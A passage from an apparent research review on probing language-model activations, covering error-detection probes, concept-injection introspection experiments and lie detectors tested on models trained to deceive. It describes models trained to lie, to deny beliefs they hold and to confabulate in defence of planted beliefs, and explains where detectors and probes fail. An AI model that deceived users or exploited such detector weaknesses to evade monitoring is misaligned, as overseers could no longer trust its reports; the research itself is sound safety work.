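The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's own verdicts, which were the probe's labels, not how well Gemma's activations reveal its errors. Gemma accepts 68 percent of its wrong answers, so a probe that copied its verdicts perfectly would accept 68 percent of them too. The probe's scores correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

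Kumaran and colleagues trained one probe on a label that depends on the facts. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's confidence and the strength of its verdict were at chance. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.679. They conclude that the network encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. The effect is real but small, and it concerns which errors the model can fix rather than whether an answer is wrong.

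The study reports no probe trained on whether the *first* answer was correct. Such a probe might reach the same verdicts as Gemma, or it might catch many of the errors that Gemma accepted. Only in the second case would the activations contain error information that the model's judgement leaves out. According to the paper, the internal evaluation contains more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but the probe's success shows only that the evaluation contains more information about the model's *verdict*.

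### Errors that researchers put there

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used a third kind of label, which marked whether they had planted an error in the problem. They built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A linear probe on the activations distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions tested. It also scored above 0.91 on types of error left out of its training.

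The same probe could not predict which problems the model would get right in the clean version but wrong in the corrupted one (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The models gave no sign of the corruption either. None of the four ordinary versions hedged in any of its 258 solutions, and when the researchers asked for a confidence score, the answers fell at two extreme values, with similar error rates at both.

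Goel and colleagues present this as a gap between detecting an error and predicting its consequences, but they trained their probe only to separate corrupted problems from clean ones. If it gives nearly every corrupted problem a score close to 1, those scores can barely rank the problems by how likely they are to cause a failure. A probe trained directly on failures might have done better. There were also few failures to predict, because a failure could count only if the clean problem had been solved, and the ordinary versions solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems.

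Goel and colleagues tried three remedies whenever the probe raised an alarm. On 65 corrupted problems, telling Qwen2.5-3B to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Having it redo the corrupted step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four answers and made one wrong. Redoing the step made the alarm far less frequent without a matching gain in accuracy, which they take as evidence that the state the probe reads is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, models this weak would have gotten many of the answers wrong even without the corruption. The paper claims only that the corruption is decodable, and it leaves interventions on activations to later work.

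### Right answers that the model does not give

A network can also contain the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the first digit of the true answer. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time on a set in which half the model's answers were wrong. Error detectors built from such probes were also more than 90 percent accurate.

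The second probe might have been doing the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues also probed for the two numbers being added. Other probes could already read these numbers well at the fifth layer, but the true answer became readable only much higher up. If the second probe were adding the numbers, it should have succeeded as soon as they were available. The researchers conclude only that the upper layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the second probe refines.

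They then used a detector on word problems that required several additions. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flag, they inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8 percent) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. It failed to correct most of the errors even though the messages pointed them out and it didn't have to notice them itself.

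On ordinary sums, a smaller share of the detector's alarms would be real errors, because Gemma gets only about 1 percent of these sums wrong. If the detector were right 90 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, then in 10,000 sums it would catch about 94 of 104 errors and raise about 990 false alarms.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied an even simpler failure. A prompt assigns "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, includes filler that repeats the competing word, and then asks for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20 percent of the time. When it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one in 74 percent of cases, against 2 percent for guessing. With twice as much filler, the probe's recovery rate fell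 to 39 percent.

The model's output comes from that same final activation, so the right word was still readable there when the network's own output weights produced a different one. When Karim and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with harmless filler, late attention components tended to restore the right word, while some late components of another type pushed the output back towards the wrong one. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy on a harder version of the task from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task when the answer is nearby, but it isn't self-correction, because the researchers supplied the answer.

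A state can also carry the right answer without registering an error. Detecting the error requires comparing the right answer with the model's answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' detectors, two probes make separate predictions and the researchers' program checks whether they match. Neither study shows that the network makes this comparison itself, and neither included asking the model whether its answer was right.

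### Why stated confidence falls behind

In small models, probes often detect errors better than the model's stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes score 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence of models with 3 to 9 billion weights is near chance. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, though only modestly in maths. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 percent under 19 conditions, including one in which only 22 percent of its answers were right. An internal measure of confidence separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of at least 0.82.

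In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding a confidence direction to the activations also changed the stated confidence. On maths questions, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45 percent up to 86 or down to 18. They infer that the network represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that its stated confidence is inaccurate because of how it reads out that chance.

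The steering result shows that a state can control the rating without reflecting accuracy. The near-zero cosine doesn't by itself show that the two signals are separate, because probes with perpendicular weights can still rank every answer identically. For example, this happens if two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. To show that the signals are separate, researchers need to compare the probes' scores as well as their weights. The same caution applies to the work of Kumaran and colleagues, who report a cosine of 0.007 between their verdict probe and a probe for how reliably Gemma knows the answer, and conclude that the verdict isn't a stand-in for difficulty.

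### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Task | Label for the probe | Baseline | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Maths with written reasoning | Final answer is wrong | Stated confidence, 0.67 | Steering, selection, revision, patching | Probe 0.95; little or no gain in accuracy |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Short trivia answers | Model's own verdict | Confidence, log-probability and correctness combined, 0.908 | Restoring or erasing one activation | Probe 0.986; restoring it recovers 74% of lost sensitivity |
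| Goel and colleagues | Arithmetic with inserted errors | Earlier step is corrupted | Best measure of output uncertainty, 0.57 to 0.69 | Rechecking, redoing a step, choosing among continuations | Probe above 0.98 for corruption, about 0.5 for failure |
| Sun and colleagues | Three-digit addition | First digit is right | Guessing, 50% accuracy | Telling the model that a step is wrong | Probe above 90% accuracy; at most 11.8% of flagged errors corrected |
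| Karim and colleagues | Recalling a word from the prompt | The right word | Guessing, 2% accuracy | Patching; repeating the assignment | Probe 74% accurate on wrong-word trials; repetition restores accuracy |

The clearest conflict is between Yuan and colleagues, who deny that the error signal has a causal role, and Kumaran and colleagues, who find one, but the two groups measured different effects. Kumaran and colleagues restored an activation and checked whether the model could again tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether its answers improved. Yuan and colleagues changed activations and looked only at the answers. Both results could hold in the same network if a state affects how the model judges an answer but doesn't contain what the model needs to produce a better one.

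Their patches also differed greatly. Kumaran and colleagues restored an activation that the network had computed for the same question and answer, so it fitted its context. Yuan and colleagues inserted activations from another solution, and the output became incoherent.

The tasks may also matter. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggestion is wrong, and a trivia answer is short enough to check in a single look back. Checking a maths solution means finding the faulty step, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Model size is a less likely explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main findings on Qwen 2.5 7B, and Yuan and colleagues tested a model of the same family and size.

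Models seem to correct more of their errors when the second attempt gives them a new way to reach the answer. Gemma 3 could use reasoning in its second attempt that it was not allowed to use in its first, and when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues' models had already reasoned step by step, and Sun and colleagues' model repeated the same sum from the same equation. In those two studies, the models seldom recovered even when the researchers knew which answers or steps were wrong.

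Combining the two designs in one experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict on each maths solution, train one probe on the verdict and another on whether the answer is right, and control for difficulty by comparing solutions to the same problem. They would then alter the signal each probe reads, one at a time, and record the verdict, the revisions and the accuracy. If the second probe detected errors that the model accepted, and altering that probe's signal changed neither the verdict nor the revisions, the result would be strong evidence, which none of the five studies has yet provided, that the network computes error information but doesn't use it.

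## Experiments that plant an internal state and ask the model about it

When Gemma rejects one of its trivia answers, researchers can check the verdict against the facts. They can't check what the model reports about the internal state behind the verdict, because they have no independent record of that state. A model might also describe its own states accurately by inferring them from the text, as an outside reader could. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

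Concept injection deals with both problems. Researchers plant a state in the network themselves, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model about it.

### Adding "bread" to an unrelated conversation

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The resulting concept vector should reflect bread rather than answering requests in general. In an invented example with two numbers, if the activation for bread is (3, 1) and the average is (1, 2), the concept vector v is (2, −1).

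The model then receives a prompt that never mentions bread. It explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, a program adds a multiple of the vector to each activation h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

With a strength α of 2, an activation of (4, 5) becomes (8, 3). Unlike in ordinary self-report, the experimenter knows the right answer to both parts of the question.

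The program adds nothing on control trials. Without these trials, a model that always claimed to detect a thought would seem perfect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has only learned to predict text, reported a thought on about 40 percent of injection trials and 42.3 percent of control trials, so its reports gave no information about whether a thought had been injected.

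Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check for this, researchers inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, conclude that a bias towards "yes" explains the whole effect on yes-or-no detection questions in the small models they studied.

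### Detection in Claude

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought and named the right concept, and did the former before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model can also infer an injection from its own output. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote the word in a sentence where it made no sense and changed its answer.

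Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up the network. In 100 control trials, the production models never reported a thought. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below 20. The same injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey also considered whether the vector makes the model more likely to discuss bread, and the model claims to detect a thought about bread as a way to bring it up. When a new prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections.

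Most trials failed. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones dominated the reply or made it incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected the model's words but not its answer about whether it detected an injected thought.

### Open models give mixed results

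Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported a thought on 4 to 54 percent of injection trials, and Llama 3.1 405B on 4 to 32 percent. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Some of the reports probably reflect a bias towards answering "yes" in strange conversations. Under one injection setting, Qwen also reported feeling as if it had hands on 29 percent of trials, and on 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at that setting more often than it made either of these claims.

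In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier, fixed exchange. They asked about the injection after it had ended, so the model had to rely on traces left in its stored computations. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When they added a document explaining how a model could access such traces, the figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent. A model can therefore deny an injection under one prompt even though it retains a signal that it can report under another. It is less clear why the document helped, because it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so general uncertainty may account for part of the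 effect.

In other experiments, the model has to say where the injection was, which removes the bias towards answering "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens in a fixed text. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

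Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that their reports distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). However, a linear probe on the same activations was 75 percent accurate in one model and 96 percent in another.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of settings. Zou and colleagues used the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to identify it. The model was right in 89.6 percent of trials when they injected at the lowest layer, but in only 37.7 percent when they injected six layers higher. A failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability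 in general, and we can't infer from success in a tuned set-up how often it would notice other disturbances.

### From a disturbance to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads to a report in the fully trained Gemma 3 27B. They used features, which are recurring patterns of activity that a separately trained program extracts from a layer. Some late features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Many earlier features respond to injections, each to a different range of concepts, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

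The same change had much less effect on naming. To test naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. The model named the correct concept 57.7 percent of the time before they reset the gates and 46.2 percent after. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore seem to rely on largely different mechanisms.

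Zou and colleagues found a similar division. One group of attention components affects whether the model reports an injection, and another affects which position it names. They copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the second group's from a run with an injection at a different position. The model named the position from the second group's run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the position from the first group's run in 3 to 5 percent.

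Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, seems to make yes-or-no reports reliable. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each training stage, and it reported injections more often than it gave false alarms only from preference training onwards. But Rubin and colleagues found that an OLMo model could locate disturbed sentences before it had undergone preference training. Preference training may therefore teach a model when to say "yes" more than how to detect a disturbance.

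### Detecting a thought without knowing which one

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something happened but lack reliable access to *what* the researchers planted. Qwen named the right concept on at most 14 percent of trials at any layer. If it had partial access to "bread", one would expect wrong guesses like "toast", but 74.8 percent of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", and both models tended to guess common words for concrete, pleasant things.

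Three further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald made the concept word appear as the model's own earlier reply, Qwen named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11.4 points more often. When they stopped the injection once the prompt ended, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at later layers. Wrong guesses also came earlier in its replies than right ones. These results fit an account in which the model detects a disturbance, starts guessing, and sometimes says the injected word, such as "bread", because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

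Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest more access than this account allows. They turned off the injection, then asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Signals in its late layers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right choice when the prompt included the explanatory document, and up to 1.66 bits with other prompts, out of a possible 3.17. Under the best prompt, these signals pointed to "programming" almost every time it was the injected concept, but never to "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave a lasting trace, perhaps by keeping a word more probable, without the model recognising the trace as an injected thought.

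Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested that possibility in models that take images as well as text. Under one injection setting, Gemma 3 27B detected and correctly named the planted concept in 31.3 percent of trials. With the same injection but a prompt asking only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept in 3.3 percent. If the vector merely made the word more likely, the two rates should have been closer. The comparison isn't decisive, because a request for the first word that comes to mind may have strong default answers. Also, none of the other four models with comparable results showed the advantage. For most models tested so far, "I detect a thought about bread" is better evidence that a concept was injected than that the concept was bread. Lindsey had already acknowledged that a model could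 detect an injection and still be wrong about the concept.

### Reacting to anything unusual

Singh and colleagues question what a model is detecting in Lindsey's design. "My activations have changed" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything irregular. They require a second-order representation, meaning a state that represents something about another of the model's states. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size, which could detect injections reliably without representing its own states.

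To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections. This is weak evidence by itself, because neither option covered an effect of the prompt. When the researchers added a third option, a manipulation of the text, Llama performed near chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

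The three-option result shows that these models don't reliably distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. It doesn't show that they respond to everything unusual, since Qwen may have favoured "nothing" because the harder question confused it. Singh and colleagues claim only that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in their strong sense. They add that even success with three options wouldn't establish it, because a model could recognise some signature of an injection without representing its own state.

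Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change *is* introspective access if the report is accurate, depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They adapt these conditions from Lindsey, who requires the model to represent the state internally but accepts a representation that captures only that a thought was unusual. Much of this dispute is about what should count as "introspection". The mechanism studies show that a report can depend on many components, but a mechanism that only signals a change could also have many components.

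Rubin and colleagues report that a linear probe could identify the disturbed sentence with 37 percent accuracy in a network with random weights, compared with about 11 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. This is a further reason for caution, because it shows that the network's structure is enough to carry the signal forward, and a model may need only to learn to read it. Someone who uses a model's report to detect tampering needs to know whether an odd prompt would produce the same report.

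Lindsey found some evidence that models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are given. When Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, models performed well above chance both at naming the concept when asked about their thoughts and at copying the sentence when asked to repeat it. But each question specified which source to report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma a blank grey image and planted a concept, so that Gemma had to distinguish the sources without this help. It reported the concept as visible in 23 percent of trials, and in 51 percent when they doubled the concept's strength.

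### What a trained detector shows about untrained models

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections, using 500 concepts and a mixture of real injections, random vectors and clean trials. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before this training. It named 71.2 percent of the concepts and gave no false alarms.

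The result shows that a model can learn to report a signal left by injections, including for concepts absent from the training, but not that the original model was already monitoring that signal. The training resembles fitting a probe in that the researchers supply the right answers. Ferrara's results support the same conclusion, since a model trained to report the interventions did so almost perfectly on the test that the eight models without this training failed.

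A trained detector may also work differently from any detection mechanism in untrained models. When Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by a method that gave very different directions from the training vectors, one of their models detected almost none of them. It also rejected 94 percent of random vectors of the same size. The training had made it sensitive to a particular family of directions rather than to disturbances in general.

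Changes that involve no labelled injections give better evidence about untrained abilities. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model may therefore fail to report some injections because it was trained not to claim to have thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' document had a comparable effect on Qwen without changing any weights.

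Training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active an internal unit was. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the unit's value during processing, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for units in late layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually correlated with it. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of this problem.

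Tang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a model correctly reports planted values but not the ones it computes naturally. They attribute this to anomaly detection. An experiment that tests only planted states can't rule out anomaly detection, so even perfect performance on injected concepts would not show that a model can report its ordinary states.

### Unusual states and false states

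Whether a state is unusual is a separate question from whether it is false. A state that represents a cow at night as a horse is false, but it can fit the context. A sudden thought of bread during arithmetic is unrelated to the conversation, but it isn't false, because a bare concept doesn't represent anything as being the case. Most injection experiments plant bare concepts like this, so they test whether a model detects an unusual state.

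Models can detect a planted disturbance even when it has no meaning. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed one of two sentences by adding random noise to its activations or setting some of their values to zero. All eight models tested could identify the disturbed sentence at least about 80 percent of the time, and most reached 100 percent. The models still answered easy questions about the sentences correctly, so the disturbance wasn't simply drawing every answer towards the disturbed sentence. Random noise has no content that could be true or false, so success on this task can't depend on detecting an error.

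One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closer to error detection. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations from *before* that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have compared its output with its earlier state, much as the communicating agents described above compare an echo with the message they chose. This check is limited, because the model tended to accept a reply that still made no sense once the earlier state matched it.

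When researchers plant a false internal state in a model, the model's output often reflects it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected objects into a model's processing of real photographs, and the objects then appeared in up to 87 percent of its captions. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions changed much less, which suggests that it still had information that could have contradicted the captions. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 32 billion weights did not detect a planted false belief and made up reasons to support it. The paper does not determine whether larger models trained to introspect would do better.

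Learning to detect injections doesn't seem to help models resist them either. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions. After they trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect injections, it gave the intended wrong answer 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the original model. The other four models they tested also became easier to mislead. This is partly because strong injections made the original models incoherent, while the trained models still gave fluent but wrong answers. A model can therefore become good at reporting disturbances without becoming better at correcting their effects, and a self-monitoring test requires both.

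To test for error detection, researchers would have to make the true state the unusual one. Suppose a prompt states several times that 7 × 8 is 54. On some trials researchers plant a state for 54 (expected but false), and on others a state for 56 (unexpected but true). A model that detects only unusual states should flag 56 as an error. A model that flagged 54 instead, and went on to calculate with 56, would come much closer to meeting Bickhard's requirement than any model that reports a planted state for bread.

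## What each test supports in evaluations, with lie detection as the main case

If a model tells a user that 7 × 8 is 54, it may have made a mistake or it may be lying. A truth probe, which predicts from the activations whether a statement is true, should give the same result in both cases because the statement is false either way. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, so a lie detector has to track what the model believes. Anyone testing the detector has to establish what the model believed in each test case.

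It is difficult to establish that a model is lying, even when researchers trained it to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) discusses a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may have changed its belief, or only taught it to give that answer by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model is not lying.

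### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal state works like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: a probe that reads the state should usually be right about facts that one would expect the model to know, such as which country Paris is in.
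- *Coherence*: the readings should be logically consistent and should survive rewording. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

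Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because truth coincides with other properties on any set of well-known facts, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". It was more than 80 percent accurate on common facts, but when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probe had some training on other negated sentences. The probe met the accuracy criterion but failed the coherence criterion, so it probably wasn't detecting truth.

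Accuracy and Use correspond to Harding's criteria of Information and Use. Herrmann and Levinstein don't need Harding's Misrepresentation criterion, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, where researchers know in advance which verb form an edit should produce, because the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. If a model recommends an umbrella for the rain, pushing its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" should make its advice worse. But correcting a false belief in a deceptive model might only make it better at deceiving.

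### Beliefs that appear in the reasoning

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some treat every user as a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". If the user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then denies it. Cooney and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the reasoning showed the belief, and checked that the belief also affected tasks outside the training. The gender models acted on it in 60 percent of new cases for one Qwen version and 78 percent for the other.

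The researchers tested four detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.85 on the instructed lies but only 0.52 on the trained ones. A classifier that uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them, which favours this detector.

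The AUROC of the probe trained on instructions fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies, and that threshold did not suit the new cases.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. Nobody knows how well detectors work on lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning, and those are the lies for which an evaluator would most need a probe.

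### A fact stated in the prompt

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a prompt that states whether a flag is 0 or 1, so the model certainly received the true value. The model should tell an ally that value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to the rival every time, then fitted a probe for the true value using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. An AUROC this close to 0 means that reversing the probe's scores would separate the two values almost perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

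That conclusion would be wrong. In every conversation with the ally, the model should report the true value, so the labels are the same for a probe that reads the true value and one that reads the value to be reported. With the rival, the model should report the opposite of the true value, such as 0 when the flag is 1. A probe that reads the value to be reported will therefore rank the rival conversations backwards when scored as a truth probe. Scored against the value to be reported, the same probe has an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. Jayabahu then fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, and it read the true value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000.

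The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with the rival. Someone monitoring a model they have never caught lying would have no such examples. The probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the flag's value by comparing two quantities. A probe could then read the value only after layer 16, rather than by layer 4. This makes simple copying less likely, but no model lied reliably in that version. Jayabahu claims only that the true value is decodable, not that the model believes it.

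### Whose belief counts during role-play

A model playing a flat-earther does not obviously lie when it says that the Earth is flat, any more than an actor does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define lying relative to the model's default belief, which is what it consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish this belief, they sampled five answers to each question and dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong. They chose this definition because a falsehood can harm a user whatever led the model to produce it. That is a good reason to detect such falsehoods, but it doesn't show that the model believes the opposite while it plays the role.

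The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers came from the assistant and half from 15 personas, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. Because a probe could separate these answers just by detecting which prompt came before them, the researchers also placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt.

A third test checked whether the probes detect instruction-following instead of truth. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

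| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
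| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe learned from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some training examples followed an instruction to answer falsely, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. The probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its result after the persona prompt is more impressive because the training contained nothing like those personas.

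By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the new probe does well on accuracy and uniformity. It was trained on three narrow subjects and worked on questions about moon landings and medieval medicine, with an AUROC of at least 0.900 on all three models. The evidence for coherence is weaker. The training included negated statements, which addresses the failure of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, but the main tests don't check compound sentences or rewordings. There is no evidence for the use criterion, because the researchers didn't change the state and observe the effect on the model's output. An evaluator could say that the probe decodes what the assistant would answer, even during role-play, but not that the model uses this state to produce its answers.

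### An answer given before the pressure

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives the answer in a neutral setting, or the model had training in which it could succeed only by internalising the fact. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all labelled using the first kind of evidence or well-known facts, and tested them on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

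In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions with no pressure, and the researchers kept a question only if the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. If a model chose a letter 80 percent of the time, the question would pass only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), compared with 33 percent if five answers had to agree. The researchers then added a hint from an "answer key" that pointed to a different letter, and collected cases where the model switched and where it didn't. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion weights, their most complex probe separated the cases with a switch from those without one almost perfectly.

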